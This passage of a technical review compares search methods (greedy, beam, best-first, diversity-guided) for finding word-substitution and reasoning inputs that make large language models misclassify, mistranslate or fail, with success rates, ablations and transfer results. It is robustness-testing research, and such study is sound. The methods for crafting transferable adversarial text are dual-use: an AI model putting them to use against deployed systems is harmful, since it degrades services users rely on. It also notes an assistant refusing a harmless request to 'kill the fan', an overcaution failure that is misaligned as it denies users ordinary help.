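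None of these studies measures the effect of replacing two words with near-synonyms, and no such measurement for a large language model seems to be available. A near-synonym keeps most of a word's meaning, so its interactions may be much weaker than those of a masked word. Measuring them would be practical for short texts. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has 4,750 pairs of edits to different words. Scoring each pair, each edit alone and the original sentence takes 4,851 queries, fewer than the 7,700 that a full beam search of width eight may need.

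## What parallel paths gain on large language models

The 2020 and 2021 benchmarks used small classifiers. Since then, three studies by largely the same team have tested greedy, beam and best-first search on chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. All three report large gains over greedy search, but every comparison changes something else along with the number of paths.

### ABS against ranked greedy search

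In the ABS study, Xiao and colleagues tested five open models on three classification tasks. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of sentences from financial news, sort items from the AG's News collection into four topics, and decide whether short film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers drew 1,000 random examples for each combination of model and task, ran every experiment three times, and averaged the results.

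The researchers compared ABS with five older methods. The most relevant are two ranked greedy searches, PWWS and TextFooler. The researchers left out genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimization because these methods took more than 500 minutes per text. The study therefore can't show how the methods that keep the most texts perform on large models.

PWWS is the fairest comparison with ABS because both take their synonyms from WordNet, while TextFooler takes them from a word embedding. However, PWWS and ABS rank words differently, and ABS also changes its beam width and brings back its best earlier text. The table gives the success rates of both, with PWWS first.

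| Model | Financial news | AG's News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 96.8%, 99.0% | 44.2%, 98.1% | 49.5%, 68.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.7%, 96.4% | 46.0%, 74.6% | 89.1%, 94.4% |
| InternLM2 20B | 70.6%, 77.6% | 54.0%, 71.6% | 81.5%, 90.0% |
| Yi 34B | 61.7%, 63.8% | 73.7%, 76.0% | 80.2%, 84.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.2%, 95.2% | 56.5%, 70.9% | 51.0%, 61.9% |

ABS had the highest success rate in all 15 combinations and beat the best older method by more than five points in ten of them. The 86% average mentioned earlier comes from the paper's abstract, but the 15 results average only 81.5%, compared with 68.2% for PWWS and 65.5% for TextFooler. ABS's 13.3-point lead over PWWS is still about six times what a beam of eight gained over greedy search in the 2020 benchmark.

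One result, for Mistral on AG's News, accounts for a good part of this lead, which falls to 10.4 points without it. ABS succeeded there on 98.1% of the texts and PWWS on 44.2%. ABS also changed more than twice the share of words that PWWS did, and its texts scored much lower on an automatic measure of fluency. The ABFS paper gives the same figure, 98.064%, for a different method, model and dataset, so one of the two may be a copying error.

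### The same methods on newer models

In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues reran ABS, PWWS and TextFooler on the same three tasks with newer models. The table gives each method's average success rate across those tasks.

| Model | PWWS | TextFooler | ABS | BASFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 59.3% | 62.6% | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 58.3% | 64.7% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 74.7% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 81.8% |
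| Yi 1.5 34B | 75.4% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.7% | 60.5% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Average | 66.3% | 67.9% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

ABS led PWWS by 7.0 points here, about half its lead in the first study. The extreme result for Mistral didn't recur. On AG's News, ABS succeeded on 66.9% of the texts against the newer version of Mistral, slightly fewer than PWWS.

Most of the remaining lead comes from Phi-4, where ABS was 24.5 points ahead of PWWS. On the other four models, its average lead was 2.7 points over PWWS and 2.2 points over TextFooler. These gains are close to the 2.1 points that a beam of eight added in 2020, even though ABS has several features that a plain beam lacks. The paper doesn't explain why Phi-4 is so different.

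BASFuzz gained another five points over ABS. But it draws its substitutes from a larger lexical database and filters them with a language model's embeddings, so this gain may have little to do with the search.

Phi-4, the newest model in these tests, dates from December 2024. There seems to be no controlled comparison of greedy and beam search on a model released in 2026.

### How much a plain beam adds

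Xiao's team also ran an ablation of ABS on Llama 2 13B, testing the method with parts of it removed. The ABFS paper reports an ablation of best-first search with the same model, datasets and WordNet synonyms. It includes what Xiao and colleagues call a standard greedy search, whose figures match those for PWWS to three decimal places. The two ablations can therefore go into one table, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

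| Method | Financial news | AG's News | Film reviews | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (greedy) | 84.7% (377) | 46.0% (459) | 89.1% (460) | 73.3% |
| Greedy with updated ranking | 82.3% (373) | 51.1% (446) | 93.0% (450) | 75.5% |
| Plain beam | 89.2% (392) | 47.6% (688) | 88.5% (469) | 75.1% |
| Beam with adaptive width | 92.4% (359) | 52.5% (471) | 90.0% (456) | 78.3% |
| Beam with backtracking | 94.2% (391) | 66.5% (728) | 91.8% (471) | 84.1% |
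| ABS (both) | 96.4% (358) | 74.6% (454) | 94.4% (450) | 88.5% |
| Best-first | 94.1% (385) | 68.6% (553) | 97.0% (455) | 86.6% |
| ABFS (best-first with updated ranking) | 95.7% (365) | 70.8% (435) | 98.1% (442) | 88.2% |

TextFooler scored 79.4%, 58.3% and 62.9% on the three datasets. It scored more than ten points higher than plain beam search on AG's News but more than 25 points lower on film reviews, which shows how much the results depend on the substitutes and the ranking.

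The plain beam scored only 1.9 points higher than PWWS on average. It scored 4.6 points higher on financial news and 1.7 points higher on AG's News, but 0.6 points lower on film reviews. On AG's News it also needed 50% more queries per success, so 100,000 queries would produce about 145 successes with the plain beam and 218 with PWWS.

A greedy search that updates its ranking did as well on average as plain beam search and used fewer queries on all three datasets. This agrees with the 2020 benchmark, where using a fixed ranking hurt performance more than keeping a single path did.

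Adding backtracking and adaptive width to the beam helped much more than the beam itself. Backtracking alone raised the average by 9.0 points, adaptive width alone by 3.1, and the two together by 13.3. Backtracking helped most on AG's News, whose items are about twice as long as the financial sentences. Xiao and colleagues conclude that early mistakes do more damage in long texts and that returning to earlier versions of the text repairs them.

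These results also fit the simpler explanation given earlier, that backtracking mainly lets the search leave a word unedited, because a long text contains more words for which every substitute weakens the attack. On AG's News, the plain beam changed 16.8% of the words and ABS changed 9.1%, which supports this explanation. A one-path search that skips such words would have tested it, but the ablation doesn't include one.

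ABS needed about as many queries per success as PWWS. The abstract gives an average saving of about 219 queries, but in the paper's results this is the largest saving in any combination. On Llama 2 13B, ABS saved between 5 and 20, so its advantage on this model doesn't come from using more queries per success, which favours the complete method. The reported times are less reliable. On financial news, adding backtracking doubled the time per success, although the number of queries stayed the same and restoring a stored text takes almost no work.

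### Best-first search and the choice of model

Replacing greedy search with best-first search had a much larger effect than replacing it with a plain beam. When greedy and best-first search both used the updated ranking, best-first search had a success rate 13.3 points higher on financial news, 19.7 higher on AG's News and 5.0 higher on film reviews, and it used slightly fewer queries. Of all the comparisons in these papers, this one comes closest to changing only the number of texts the search keeps.

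The ABFS study ran its ablation on a model that was favourable to ABFS. Across all five models in the study, ABFS had an average success rate of about 74%, 6 points higher than PWWS. Its lead was 14.9 points on Llama 2 13B and zero on Llama 2 70B. One of the greedy methods had the highest success rate in four of the 15 combinations, three of them on Llama 2 70B. The gains in the ablation are therefore probably larger than a tester would see on other models.

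### Most of these failures needed about one edit

ABS and ABFS edit the instructions to the model as well as the text it classifies. The instructions for film reviews are about 85 words long. They tell the model to act as a classifier, name the labels and specify the format of the answer. Sentences in the financial dataset average 25 words, so most of the words that the search could edit there are in the instructions.

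On financial news with Llama 2 13B, ABS had a change rate of 1.2%. Changing one word in a 25-word sentence would already be 4%, so the rate must be a share of the whole input. If the input is about 110 words, one word is 0.9%, which means that ABS changed about 1.3 words per success and PWWS about 1.5. Since every success needs at least one changed word, most successes changed exactly one.

Full greedy search always finds a failure that needs only one edit. A ranked search can miss it, because it may already have changed other words by the time it reaches the right one. PWWS, TextFooler and the plain beam are all ranked searches, and all did worse than ABS and ABFS on Llama 2 13B. The ranking may therefore explain part of the gap, and a full greedy search might not have fallen as far behind.

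AG's News provides the best evidence for this. PWWS changed 12.9% of the words there, the plain beam 16.8% and ABS 9.1%, or roughly 17, 22 and 12 words in an input of about 130. ABFS succeeded on 70.8% of the same kind of text with a change rate of 0.9%, or about one word. Most of these model failures were one edit away from the original, so finding them didn't require the long combinations of edits where a beam should help. The ranked searches passed over them.

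ABFS finds such failures because, like full greedy search, it tries substitutes for every word of the original text before it edits any of the results. The queue affects the search only after that. On financial news, ABFS used 365 queries per success. Ranking a 110-word input takes about 110 queries, which leaves about 255 for trying substitutes, so many searches probably ended before the queue came into use.

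A full greedy search would not have taken very many queries either. If 60 of the 110 words are not stop words and each has five substitutes, the first round takes 300 queries, compared with 358 per success for ABS. With ten substitutes per word, it would take 600. The researchers instead compared their methods with ranked versions of greedy search that use fewer queries, as most testers would when each query takes a few seconds. Their results are a good guide to what a tester gains by replacing PWWS with ABS, but they don't reliably show how much the additional paths contribute.

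### Translation

BASFuzz is the only one of the three methods that its designers tested mainly on translation. Xiao and colleagues gave the five newer models news sentences to translate from Czech, German and Russian into English, with 1,000 sentences per experiment and six repetitions. The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of model and language.

| Method | Success rate | Change rate |
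|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% | 3.7% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 8.5% |
| ABFS | 58.7% | 6.9% |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The 90% mentioned earlier is BASFuzz's best single result, for translation from German with Llama 3 70B. BASFuzz had the highest success rate in every combination, though its lead over MORPHEUS for Russian with Mistral was only 0.01 points.

MORPHEUS, a method from 2020, changes the grammatical forms of words instead of replacing them with synonyms. It came within 5.3 points of BASFuzz but changed almost five times the share of words and used about 590 more queries per success. The two methods search different spaces, so comparing their results can't show which search method is better.

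GreedyFuzz, which the researchers built for this study and describe as standard fuzz testing with a classical greedy search, seems to offer the comparison that is missing elsewhere. Its success rate never rose above 8.6%, which at first sight suggests that keeping only one path works very badly.

Greedy search alone can't explain GreedyFuzz's low average success rate on the classification tasks. GreedyFuzz averaged 33%, while PWWS and TextFooler, which are also greedy, averaged 66% and 68%. On AG's News with Yi 1.5, GreedyFuzz succeeded on 2.2% of the texts and PWWS on 75.3%, but on financial news with InternLM2.5, GreedyFuzz and PWWS were almost equal. The choice of edits or an early stopping rule may explain these differences, but the paper doesn't describe GreedyFuzz in enough detail to tell.

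The comparison with ABS has a different problem. ABS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which covers English, while BASFuzz uses a multilingual version. The sentences were in Czech, German and Russian, so if the researchers used ABS unchanged, it could edit few words outside the English instructions.

Two ablations on Phi-4 show how much this matters. The table gives average success rates over the three languages.

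| Search | Substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | WordNet | 49.7% |
| BASFuzz | WordNet | 58.7% |
| Plain beam | BASFuzz's own | 60.3% |
| Beam with entropy-based width | BASFuzz's own | 61.9% |
| Beam with annealing | BASFuzz's own | 64.1% |
| BASFuzz | BASFuzz's own | 69.1% |

BASFuzz led ABS by 19.4 points on this model, but restricting it to WordNet cut that lead by 10.4 points. A plain beam with the better substitutes also beat ABS by more than ten points. For this task, a good list of substitutes helped at least as much as a more sophisticated beam.

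The refinements helped when the substitutes stayed the same. Annealing added 3.8 points to the plain beam, and the entropy-based width added 1.6. The complete BASFuzz method added 8.7 and needed slightly fewer queries per success than the plain beam. It gained more than the two refinements' separate gains combined, possibly because it also usually carries the best text so far into the next round. The ablation doesn't test this feature alone, but in ABS the corresponding feature contributed more than the adaptive width did.

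Neither ablation tests greedy search, a beam of one, with BASFuzz's substitutes. That experiment would take little compute, because BASFuzz starts with a beam of only two. The translation results therefore support improving a plain beam but don't show how much a plain beam gains over greedy search.

### Harder versions of reasoning problems

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compares beam search with random sampling in tests of reasoning. It starts from templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering. One template asks how long someone needs to peel and sauté a quantity of food. A program can change the name, the food and the numbers, within limits that keep the arithmetic sensible. The template calculates the correct answer for each version, which avoids the doubts about meaning that arise with synonyms.

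To get a graded score, Mondorf and colleagues measured how far the model's response is from its usual correct responses to the same template. They averaged the model's internal state over the response, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and calculated

D = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ),

where H is this average, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same quantity over 200 correct responses. A large D means that the response is unusual. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, a wrong answer had a higher D than a right one in 80% of pairs. The perplexity of the response, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, did no better than chance. The method requires access to the inside of the model, so it works only on models with open weights.

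The search kept 16 versions of each problem and ran for 15 rounds. In each round, it created new versions by changing one detail at a time and added some completely new ones at random. It chose most of the versions for the model to answer using an estimate that took little compute, and picked the rest at random. It then selected the next 16 from the old and new versions.

This design avoids several weaknesses of a plain beam. The search can undo a bad choice by changing the same detail again, and it can keep an old version after a bad round. The random additions let it reach parts of the search space that early scores would have ruled out.

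Mondorf and colleagues compared the beam search with the same number of randomly sampled versions, up to 3,840 per template. Relative to the original school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the versions from the beam search and 9.7% on the random ones. Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy fell by 9.0% and 2.2%, respectively. After six rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the typical beam contained only problems that the model got wrong.

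These results show that a search guided by a good score finds failures faster than blind sampling with the same resources. They don't show that the search needs 16 paths, because a greedy search with the same score and the same random additions might have done nearly as well. Mondorf and colleagues mention related evidence from Hsieh and colleagues (2024), who searched for better wordings of long prompts and found that combining greedy search with a beam could beat purely greedy methods.

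The advantage of guided search over random sampling also depends on how often the model fails, and is greatest for robust models and rare failures. If a model fails on 10% of the versions of a problem, 44 random versions are enough to find a failure with 99% probability, and beam search adds little. If it fails on one version in 10,000, testing 3,840 random versions will find a failure only about a third of the time.

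It may also be more useful for training than the earlier argument for greedy search implies. That argument is based on the assumption that it rarely matters which failures end up in the training data. Mondorf and colleagues divided versions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly into three equal groups by D and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Accuracy on problems from other templates rose from 69.3% before training to 72.9% with the lowest-D group, 81.1% with the middle group and 83.0% with the highest.

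On the hardest test problems, the copy trained on the lowest group answered 36.8% correctly, while the copy trained on the highest group answered 85.7% correctly. A method that produces many easy failures may therefore be less useful than one that produces fewer, harder ones. However, all the training examples came from the same beam search, so the experiment doesn't show whether greedy search would have found fewer of the hard ones.

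## Whether a beam holds different candidates

Keeping several texts in a beam delays commitment only if those texts lead to different final texts. In the ABS paper, Xiao and colleagues write that beam search maintains "a diverse pool of candidate solutions", and in the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues argue that parallel paths make the edits more diverse. Neither paper measures how much the texts in a beam differ.

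Researchers who use beam search to generate text have complained for ten years that its candidates are too similar. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) noted in *Diverse Beam Search* that the sequences beam search returns "differ only slightly from each other". *Creative Beam Search* (2024) describes them as minor variations of a single sequence, and *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to generate text from a model, still lists repetitive output as a weakness. In a search for adversarial text, these near-copies have edits in common.

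### How near-copies fill a beam

Standard beam search ranks each candidate only by its own score. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) links this to the heavy overlap between the results. Suppose a text scores 0.05 and the model fails above 0.50. Five edits, each to a different word, raise the score by fixed amounts: a by 0.20, b by 0.12, c by 0.10, d by 0.09 and e by 0.04. The table shows what a beam of four holds when the program keeps duplicates and when it merges them.

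| Round | Duplicates kept | Duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | ab, ab, ac, ac | ab, ac, ad, ae |
| 3 | abc, abc, abc, abc | abc, abd, acd, abe |

In the second round, the program makes ab twice, once from a and once from b. Both copies score 0.37, and the two copies of ac score 0.35, so two texts fill all four places in the beam. In the third round, each of the four can become abc, which has the highest score. The beam then holds four copies of abc, so the search is greedy from that point on.

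Duplicates multiply as the search goes on, because a program can make the same four edits in 24 different orders. The program can merge them without extra queries by comparing sets of edits. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) defines a changed text in this way, as a set of substitutions, each tied to a position.

TextAttack's beam search doesn't merge duplicates, and Yoo and colleagues used that library for their 2020 benchmark. Duplicates may therefore be one reason a beam of eight gained only about two points over greedy search there. Rerunning the benchmark with duplicates merged would show how much they affect the result. ABS and BASFuzz avoid the problem because they edit words in a fixed order, which leaves only one way to reach each set of edits.

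Merging doesn't prevent the other problem in the table: from the second round on, every text in the merged beam contains a. The best pair without a is bc, which scores 0.27. The beam keeps ae instead because it scores 0.29, even though e adds almost nothing. One strong edit can therefore spread to every text in a beam within two rounds. If that edit is misleading, as a was in the earlier a-b-c example, it misdirects all four paths.

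A fixed order of edits leads to other kinds of near-copies, such as texts that differ only in the substitute for one important word. Zhu and colleagues' BeamAttack lets old texts compete with new ones, so its beam can also hold both a text and a version of it with one more edit.

### Measuring the differences

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of words changed in at least one text in the beam. After the second round, this is three for the beam with duplicates and five for the merged beam. This count does not show that all the merged texts have *a* in common.

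A better measure is the average distance between pairs of texts, such as the number of words in which they differ. Two texts with two edits each can differ in up to four words. The average is 1.3 for the beam with duplicates and 2.0 for the merged beam. Counting words gives a change from "film" to "movie" the same weight as any other, so some researchers measure the distance between the texts' embeddings instead.

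Testers can also ignore the beam and look at the failures that the search finds. They group similar failures into clusters and calculate

coverage = clusters with at least one failure / all clusters,

normalized entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K,

where K is the number of clusters and pₖ is the share of failures in cluster k. Suppose two methods each find ten failures in four clusters, one with seven, one, one and one, and the other with three, three, two and two. Both have a coverage of 100%, but their normalized entropies are 0.68 and 0.99, because most of the first method's failures are of the same kind.

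BASFuzz sets its beam width using an entropy that depends on the scores of the texts, not on their wording.

### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar and colleagues' remedy is to divide the beam into groups. The first group works like an ordinary beam. Each later group loses points for candidates that resemble those in the groups before it. Applied to adversarial text, the rule is

adjusted score(x) = score(x) − λ Σ similarity(x, z),

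where the sum runs over every text z that the earlier groups have chosen in this round, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With one group, this is plain beam search. With as many groups as places, each group is a greedy search that avoids the choices of the earlier ones.

Suppose the beam of four has two groups of two, similarity is the number of shared edits, and the penalty weight λ is 0.12. In the first round, the first group takes a and b. For the second group, the penalty lowers the score of a from 0.25 to 0.13 and that of b from 0.17 to 0.05, so the second group takes c (0.15) and d (0.14). In the second round, the first group takes ab and ac, and the second group can build only on c and d.

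| Candidate | Score | Edits shared with ab and ac | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.35 | 3 | −0.01 |
| ad | 0.34 | 2 | 0.10 |
| bc | 0.27 | 2 | 0.03 |
| bd | 0.26 | 1 | 0.14 |
| cd | 0.24 | 1 | 0.12 |
| ce | 0.19 | 1 | 0.07 |
| de | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The grouped beam keeps de and bd, so half the beam no longer depends on a, and the average distance between the four texts rises from 2.0 to 3.0. But de scores only 0.18, while every text in the merged beam scored at least 0.29. λ has to be large enough to change which texts are kept, but not so large that the later groups fill with texts that are different but useless.

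The penalty also can't identify the right candidate among the different ones. In the earlier four-edit example, a beam of two lost b and missed bc. Two groups of one would also miss bc, because the second group would take d, which shares no edit with a and scores higher than b.

*Determinantal Beam Search* avoids the need for groups by scoring the whole beam at once. For two texts with scores s₁ and s₂ and similarity r between 0 and 1, a simple version of its rule picks the pair with the highest value of

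s₁s₂(1 − r²).

Two copies of the same text have a similarity of 1 and a value of zero, so they never enter the beam together. If the rule ignores similarity, it becomes standard beam search. In machine translation, this method produced more varied sets of translations than standard beam search, with little loss in BLEU score.

Adding random candidates is simpler. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) describes a search for texts that are hard to translate, which in each round keeps the best candidates from the whole beam and adds 15 at random from the rest to prevent premature convergence. In the five-edit example, the merged beam holds all four pairs that contain edit *a*, so any random addition in the second round would bring back a pair without it.

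None of these remedies needs extra queries to compare texts, but larger beams and random additions add queries in the next round. No published study seems to compare plain and diverse beam search for word-substitution attacks on a large language model.

### One failure or many kinds

How much diversity matters depends on what the tester wants. If one failure per text is enough, diversity helps only if it keeps a path the search would otherwise have dropped. Yoo and colleagues describe the effect of the search method on success rates as "modest", and a narrow search is often enough. Still, Vijayakumar and colleagues found that diverse beam search also improved the single best output in text generation, so it might raise success rates too.

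A developer who wants to repair a system needs to know the different ways it fails, and learns little more from a thousand failures with the same cause than from one. Ordinary beam search is badly suited to finding different kinds of failure, even if it continues after finding the first one. If ab makes the model fail, abc, abd and abe may too, but they probably expose the same weakness. To count failures more fairly, the developer could first remove every edit that isn't needed to cause them, which would reduce all four texts to ab.

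Testing many inputs already produces some varied failures, since those on a film review and a bank report differ in content. But the failures may still share a cause, such as a model's reaction to one rare synonym.

### Searches that reward new failures

Two studies by largely the same researchers test whole applications and compare the kinds of failure they find. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants. Its program builds each request from 13 features rather than editing a fixed text. The features include the type of venue, the price, the politeness of the wording and speech errors such as missing words, and they allow about 11.7 million combinations. A language model turns a combination into a request, such as one for an Italian bar with a rating of four.

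STELLAR searches with a genetic algorithm that keeps 20 requests, exchanges features between them and changes some at random. It scores both the assistant's reply and how well the recommended venue fits the request. Across all its tests, including one that checked whether models give unsafe answers, STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods it was compared with. It removes requests that are too similar to others (a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings), but Sorokin and colleagues say it "does not explicitly target diversity".

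Their follow-up does. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, keep an archive of failures and give each new request a second kind of score:

distance(x) = min over archived failures t of d(x, t),

where d is the distance between embeddings. A request does well only if it is far from every failure in the archive. The search treats this as a separate goal instead of subtracting a penalty, so it can keep a request that is new but not yet close to failure. It also replaces some of the weakest requests in each round with new ones. In the version called STELLAR-DS, the program draws several random replacements and takes the one furthest from the archive.

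The researchers ran each method six times per model, for two hours each time. They tested public and BMW versions of two assistants, one for navigation and one that controls windows, lights and heating. The table gives the average number of failures over three models for three of these four systems, with cluster coverage in brackets.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
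| Navigation, public version | 136 (75%) | 91 (86%) | 50 (82%) |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 (94%) | 147 (99%) | 125 (94%) |
| Car control, public version | 90 (47%) | 50 (50%) | 25 (54%) |

Rewarding diversity reduced the number of failures found by between a quarter and almost half, and raised coverage by 3 to 11 percentage points. On BMW's car-control system, coverage was 95% to 96% for all three methods. Across all the systems in the study, including the safety test, STELLAR-DS and random requests both averaged 78%, compared with 72% for STELLAR. Random testing therefore found fewer failures, but they were just as varied.

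For these coverage figures, Sorokin and colleagues sampled the same number of failures from every method, equal to the number found by the least successful method for that model and run. This allows a fair comparison of variety, but a tester keeps every failure. STELLAR's 45 extra failures on the public navigation assistant may include some of the kinds missing from its sample. The study doesn't report coverage for the full sets, so it doesn't show that STELLAR-DS finds more kinds of failure in two hours.

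The first study seems to have used the full sets, and in that study STELLAR did better than random testing on navigation. With GPT-5-chat, its coverage was 96% on the public version and 99% on BMW's, compared with 87% and 96% for random requests. A method that finds more failures reaches more clusters even if its failures are no more varied.

Clusters are also only a rough guide to causes, because the program groups failures by the wording of requests and replies. For BMW's car-control system with GPT-5, a BMW expert looked at 20 tests from each cluster and merged related clusters into six types of failure. The most common was ignoring part of a request. In another, the assistant tended to turn lights off, or leave them off, when a request left out the word "on". It also refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because it took "kill" as a sign of harmful intent. These types are more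 useful to a developer than a failure count, and a search that kept finding the most common type might never have found the others.

Neither study uses beam search, and both change whole requests instead of single words. They show that a search can give up some failures to gain variety, but not that keeping several candidates is enough to produce it. STELLAR keeps 20 requests at a time, but its failures were less varied than those from random testing.

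### Whether the failures transfer to other models

A text transfers if the search found it with one model and it also makes another model fail. Xiao and colleagues argue in the ABS paper that a diverse beam makes transfer more likely. They tested texts made for Llama 2 13B on Llama 2 70B, and the reverse. The table gives the share of texts that transferred for the greedy method PWWS and for ABS.

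| Texts and direction | PWWS | ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news, 13B to 70B | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| Financial news, 70B to 13B | 82.1% | 84.3% |
| AG's News, 13B to 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| AG's News, 70B to 13B | 84.0% | 88.1% |
| Film reviews, 13B to 70B | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Film reviews, 70B to 13B | 75.4% | 82.3% |

ABS's texts transferred more often than PWWS's in every comparison, by 3.3 points on average. The direction of transfer mattered far more; on AG's News, PWWS's transfer rate was 28 points higher from the larger model to the smaller one than in the reverse direction. The experiment didn't include plain beam search, so backtracking or the ranking of words could explain ABS's lead just as well as diversity.

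The two methods' transfer rates are also measured on different texts, because each rate covers only the texts that fooled the first model. PWWS fooled Llama 2 70B on 56.5% of the AG's News items, and 84.0% of those texts also fooled the 13B model. That is about 47% of all the items, close to the 46.0% success rate PWWS had when it searched against the 13B model directly. A high transfer rate may mean only that the same items are easy to attack on both models.

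From 1,000 AG's News items that Llama 2 13B labels correctly, ABS would produce about 433 texts that fool both that model and the 70B model, compared with 258 for PWWS. Nearly all of this advantage comes from ABS's higher success rate on the 13B model.

The BASFuzz study repeated the test on translation with Phi-4 14B and Llama 3 70B. The table gives averages over Czech, German and Russian.

| Method | Phi-4 to Llama 3 | Llama 3 to Phi-4 |
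|---|---|---|
| MORPHEUS | 80.1% | 38.1% |
| ABS | 82.8% | 42.6% |
| ABFS | 81.9% | 43.1% |
| BASFuzz | 87.1% | 55.3% |

BASFuzz had a clear lead, but Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its substitutes and don't mention the beam in their explanation. ABS and ABFS did about equally well, although one uses a beam and the other a queue.

Transfer rates also depend on which texts are tested. On Czech sentences, ABS succeeded on 71.0% when it searched Llama 3 directly, but 87.2% of the texts it had made for Phi-4 also worked on Llama 3. Those texts came from the 41.9% of sentences on which ABS had succeeded against Phi-4, which were probably the easier ones. Some sentences may also get a low BLEU score whichever model translates them, because a correct translation can differ from the reference, and these apparent failures would transfer whatever the search method.

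A fair test would use only inputs that the second model handled correctly before any edits and on which both greedy and beam search had fooled the first model. It would also let each search return several texts per input that fool the first model, since diversity could help most there. If each text has a 58% chance of transferring and the chances are independent, at least one of three will transfer 93% of the time. Three near-copies would mostly succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one transfers would stay much closer to 58%. ABS returns only one text per input, so it doesn't use this possible advantage of a diverse beam.

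## Whether the score can be trusted

Different candidates help only if the program can identify which ones to keep. Greedy and beam search both keep the highest-scoring texts, on the assumption that a higher score means a text is closer to causing a failure. For example, Xiao and colleagues state in the ABFS paper that the lower the model's confidence in its original label, the closer the text is to changing that label. How well this assumption holds depends on where the score comes from.

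### Sources of the score

Token probabilities give the most fine-grained scores. A language model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, so a program can read the probability of the right label and detect tiny changes in it. Because some providers don't disclose these probabilities, the ABS prompt instructs the model to write its confidence in each label.

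*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence is only more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Recent measurements support this. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above the models' accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

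Overconfidence alone wouldn't mislead a search, which only compares versions of the same text, because the order would stay the same if every figure were 20 points too high. But most of the figures bunch together at the top, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.986 when the request for an answer was reworded, but 0.913 when the request for a confidence figure was reworded. ABS also edits the instructions, so an edit may lower the stated confidence only because it changed how the prompt asks for it.

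Larger models may give steadier scores. *Look It Up* (2025) used two different wordings to ask GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet how confident they were on 100 questions, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But these correlations were calculated across different questions, some much harder than others. A search has to rank near-identical versions of one text, where the real differences are smaller and the same noise matters more.

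In the ABS paper, Xiao and colleagues blame hallucination for "unstable or incorrect confidence outputs" on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They ran their ablation on Llama 2 13B, so the best evidence on what each part of ABS contributes comes from a model whose scores they consider unreliable. They ask the model to list each label with its confidence, but not to give a separate answer. The program presumably takes the label with the highest confidence as the answer, in which case an error in the confidence scores can also create an apparent failure.

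When testing translation, BASFuzz compares every output with the same reference. But Xiao and colleagues also allow substitutes with a broader or narrower meaning, such as "car" for "vehicle", so a correct translation of the edited text can differ from the reference. Suppose a ten-word translation differs from the reference only in its fourth and seventh words. Every sequence of four words contains at least one of them, so none matches and the standard BLEU formula gives zero. The translation then falls below the failure threshold of 0.2, even if the model translated both substitutes correctly.

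If the program receives only the final label, every text that hasn't made the model fail gets the same score. The program can create a graded score by sending each text several times with random sampling on and counting the right answers, but this takes many queries. If the model gives the right label 90% of the time, measuring that rate with 20 queries gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and reducing the error to one point takes 900 queries.

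### Plateaus and rounded scores

A plateau is a group of neighbouring texts with the same score. Suppose the model outputs 95% confidence after each of the 100 possible first edits to the 20-word sentence, and only one pair of edits makes the model fail. Greedy search has to pick its first edit arbitrarily, with a 2% chance of picking one of that pair. Beam search that keeps eight edits at random has a 15% chance of keeping at least one of them. It then tests up to 760 of the 4,750 possible pairs, and testing 760 pairs at random would find the failure 16% of the time. Beam search is therefore no better than random testing on a plateau. It can do worse if the program breaks ties by taking the first texts on its list, because all eight may then change one of the first two words.

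Among the more complicated methods, ABS responds to a plateau by narrowing its beam to a single text from the second round on, while ABFS adds nothing to its queue and so stops after the first round. Plateaus affect BASFuzz less because most of its beam is random anyway.

Rounding the scores can even help the search. In the earlier four-edit example, a beam of two missed the successful pair bc because a (0.40) and d (0.38) scored higher than b (0.35). Rounded to one decimal place, all three score 0.4. A beam of two that breaks ties at random then keeps b two times out of three and finds bc.

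A search that tries every possible single edit finds all the one-edit failures whatever the scores are, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the score is informative.

### Lucky scores

Even if a score is right on average, its random errors affect which texts the program keeps. Suppose 100 texts are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the text's true value, or about 3.2 with 1,000 texts.

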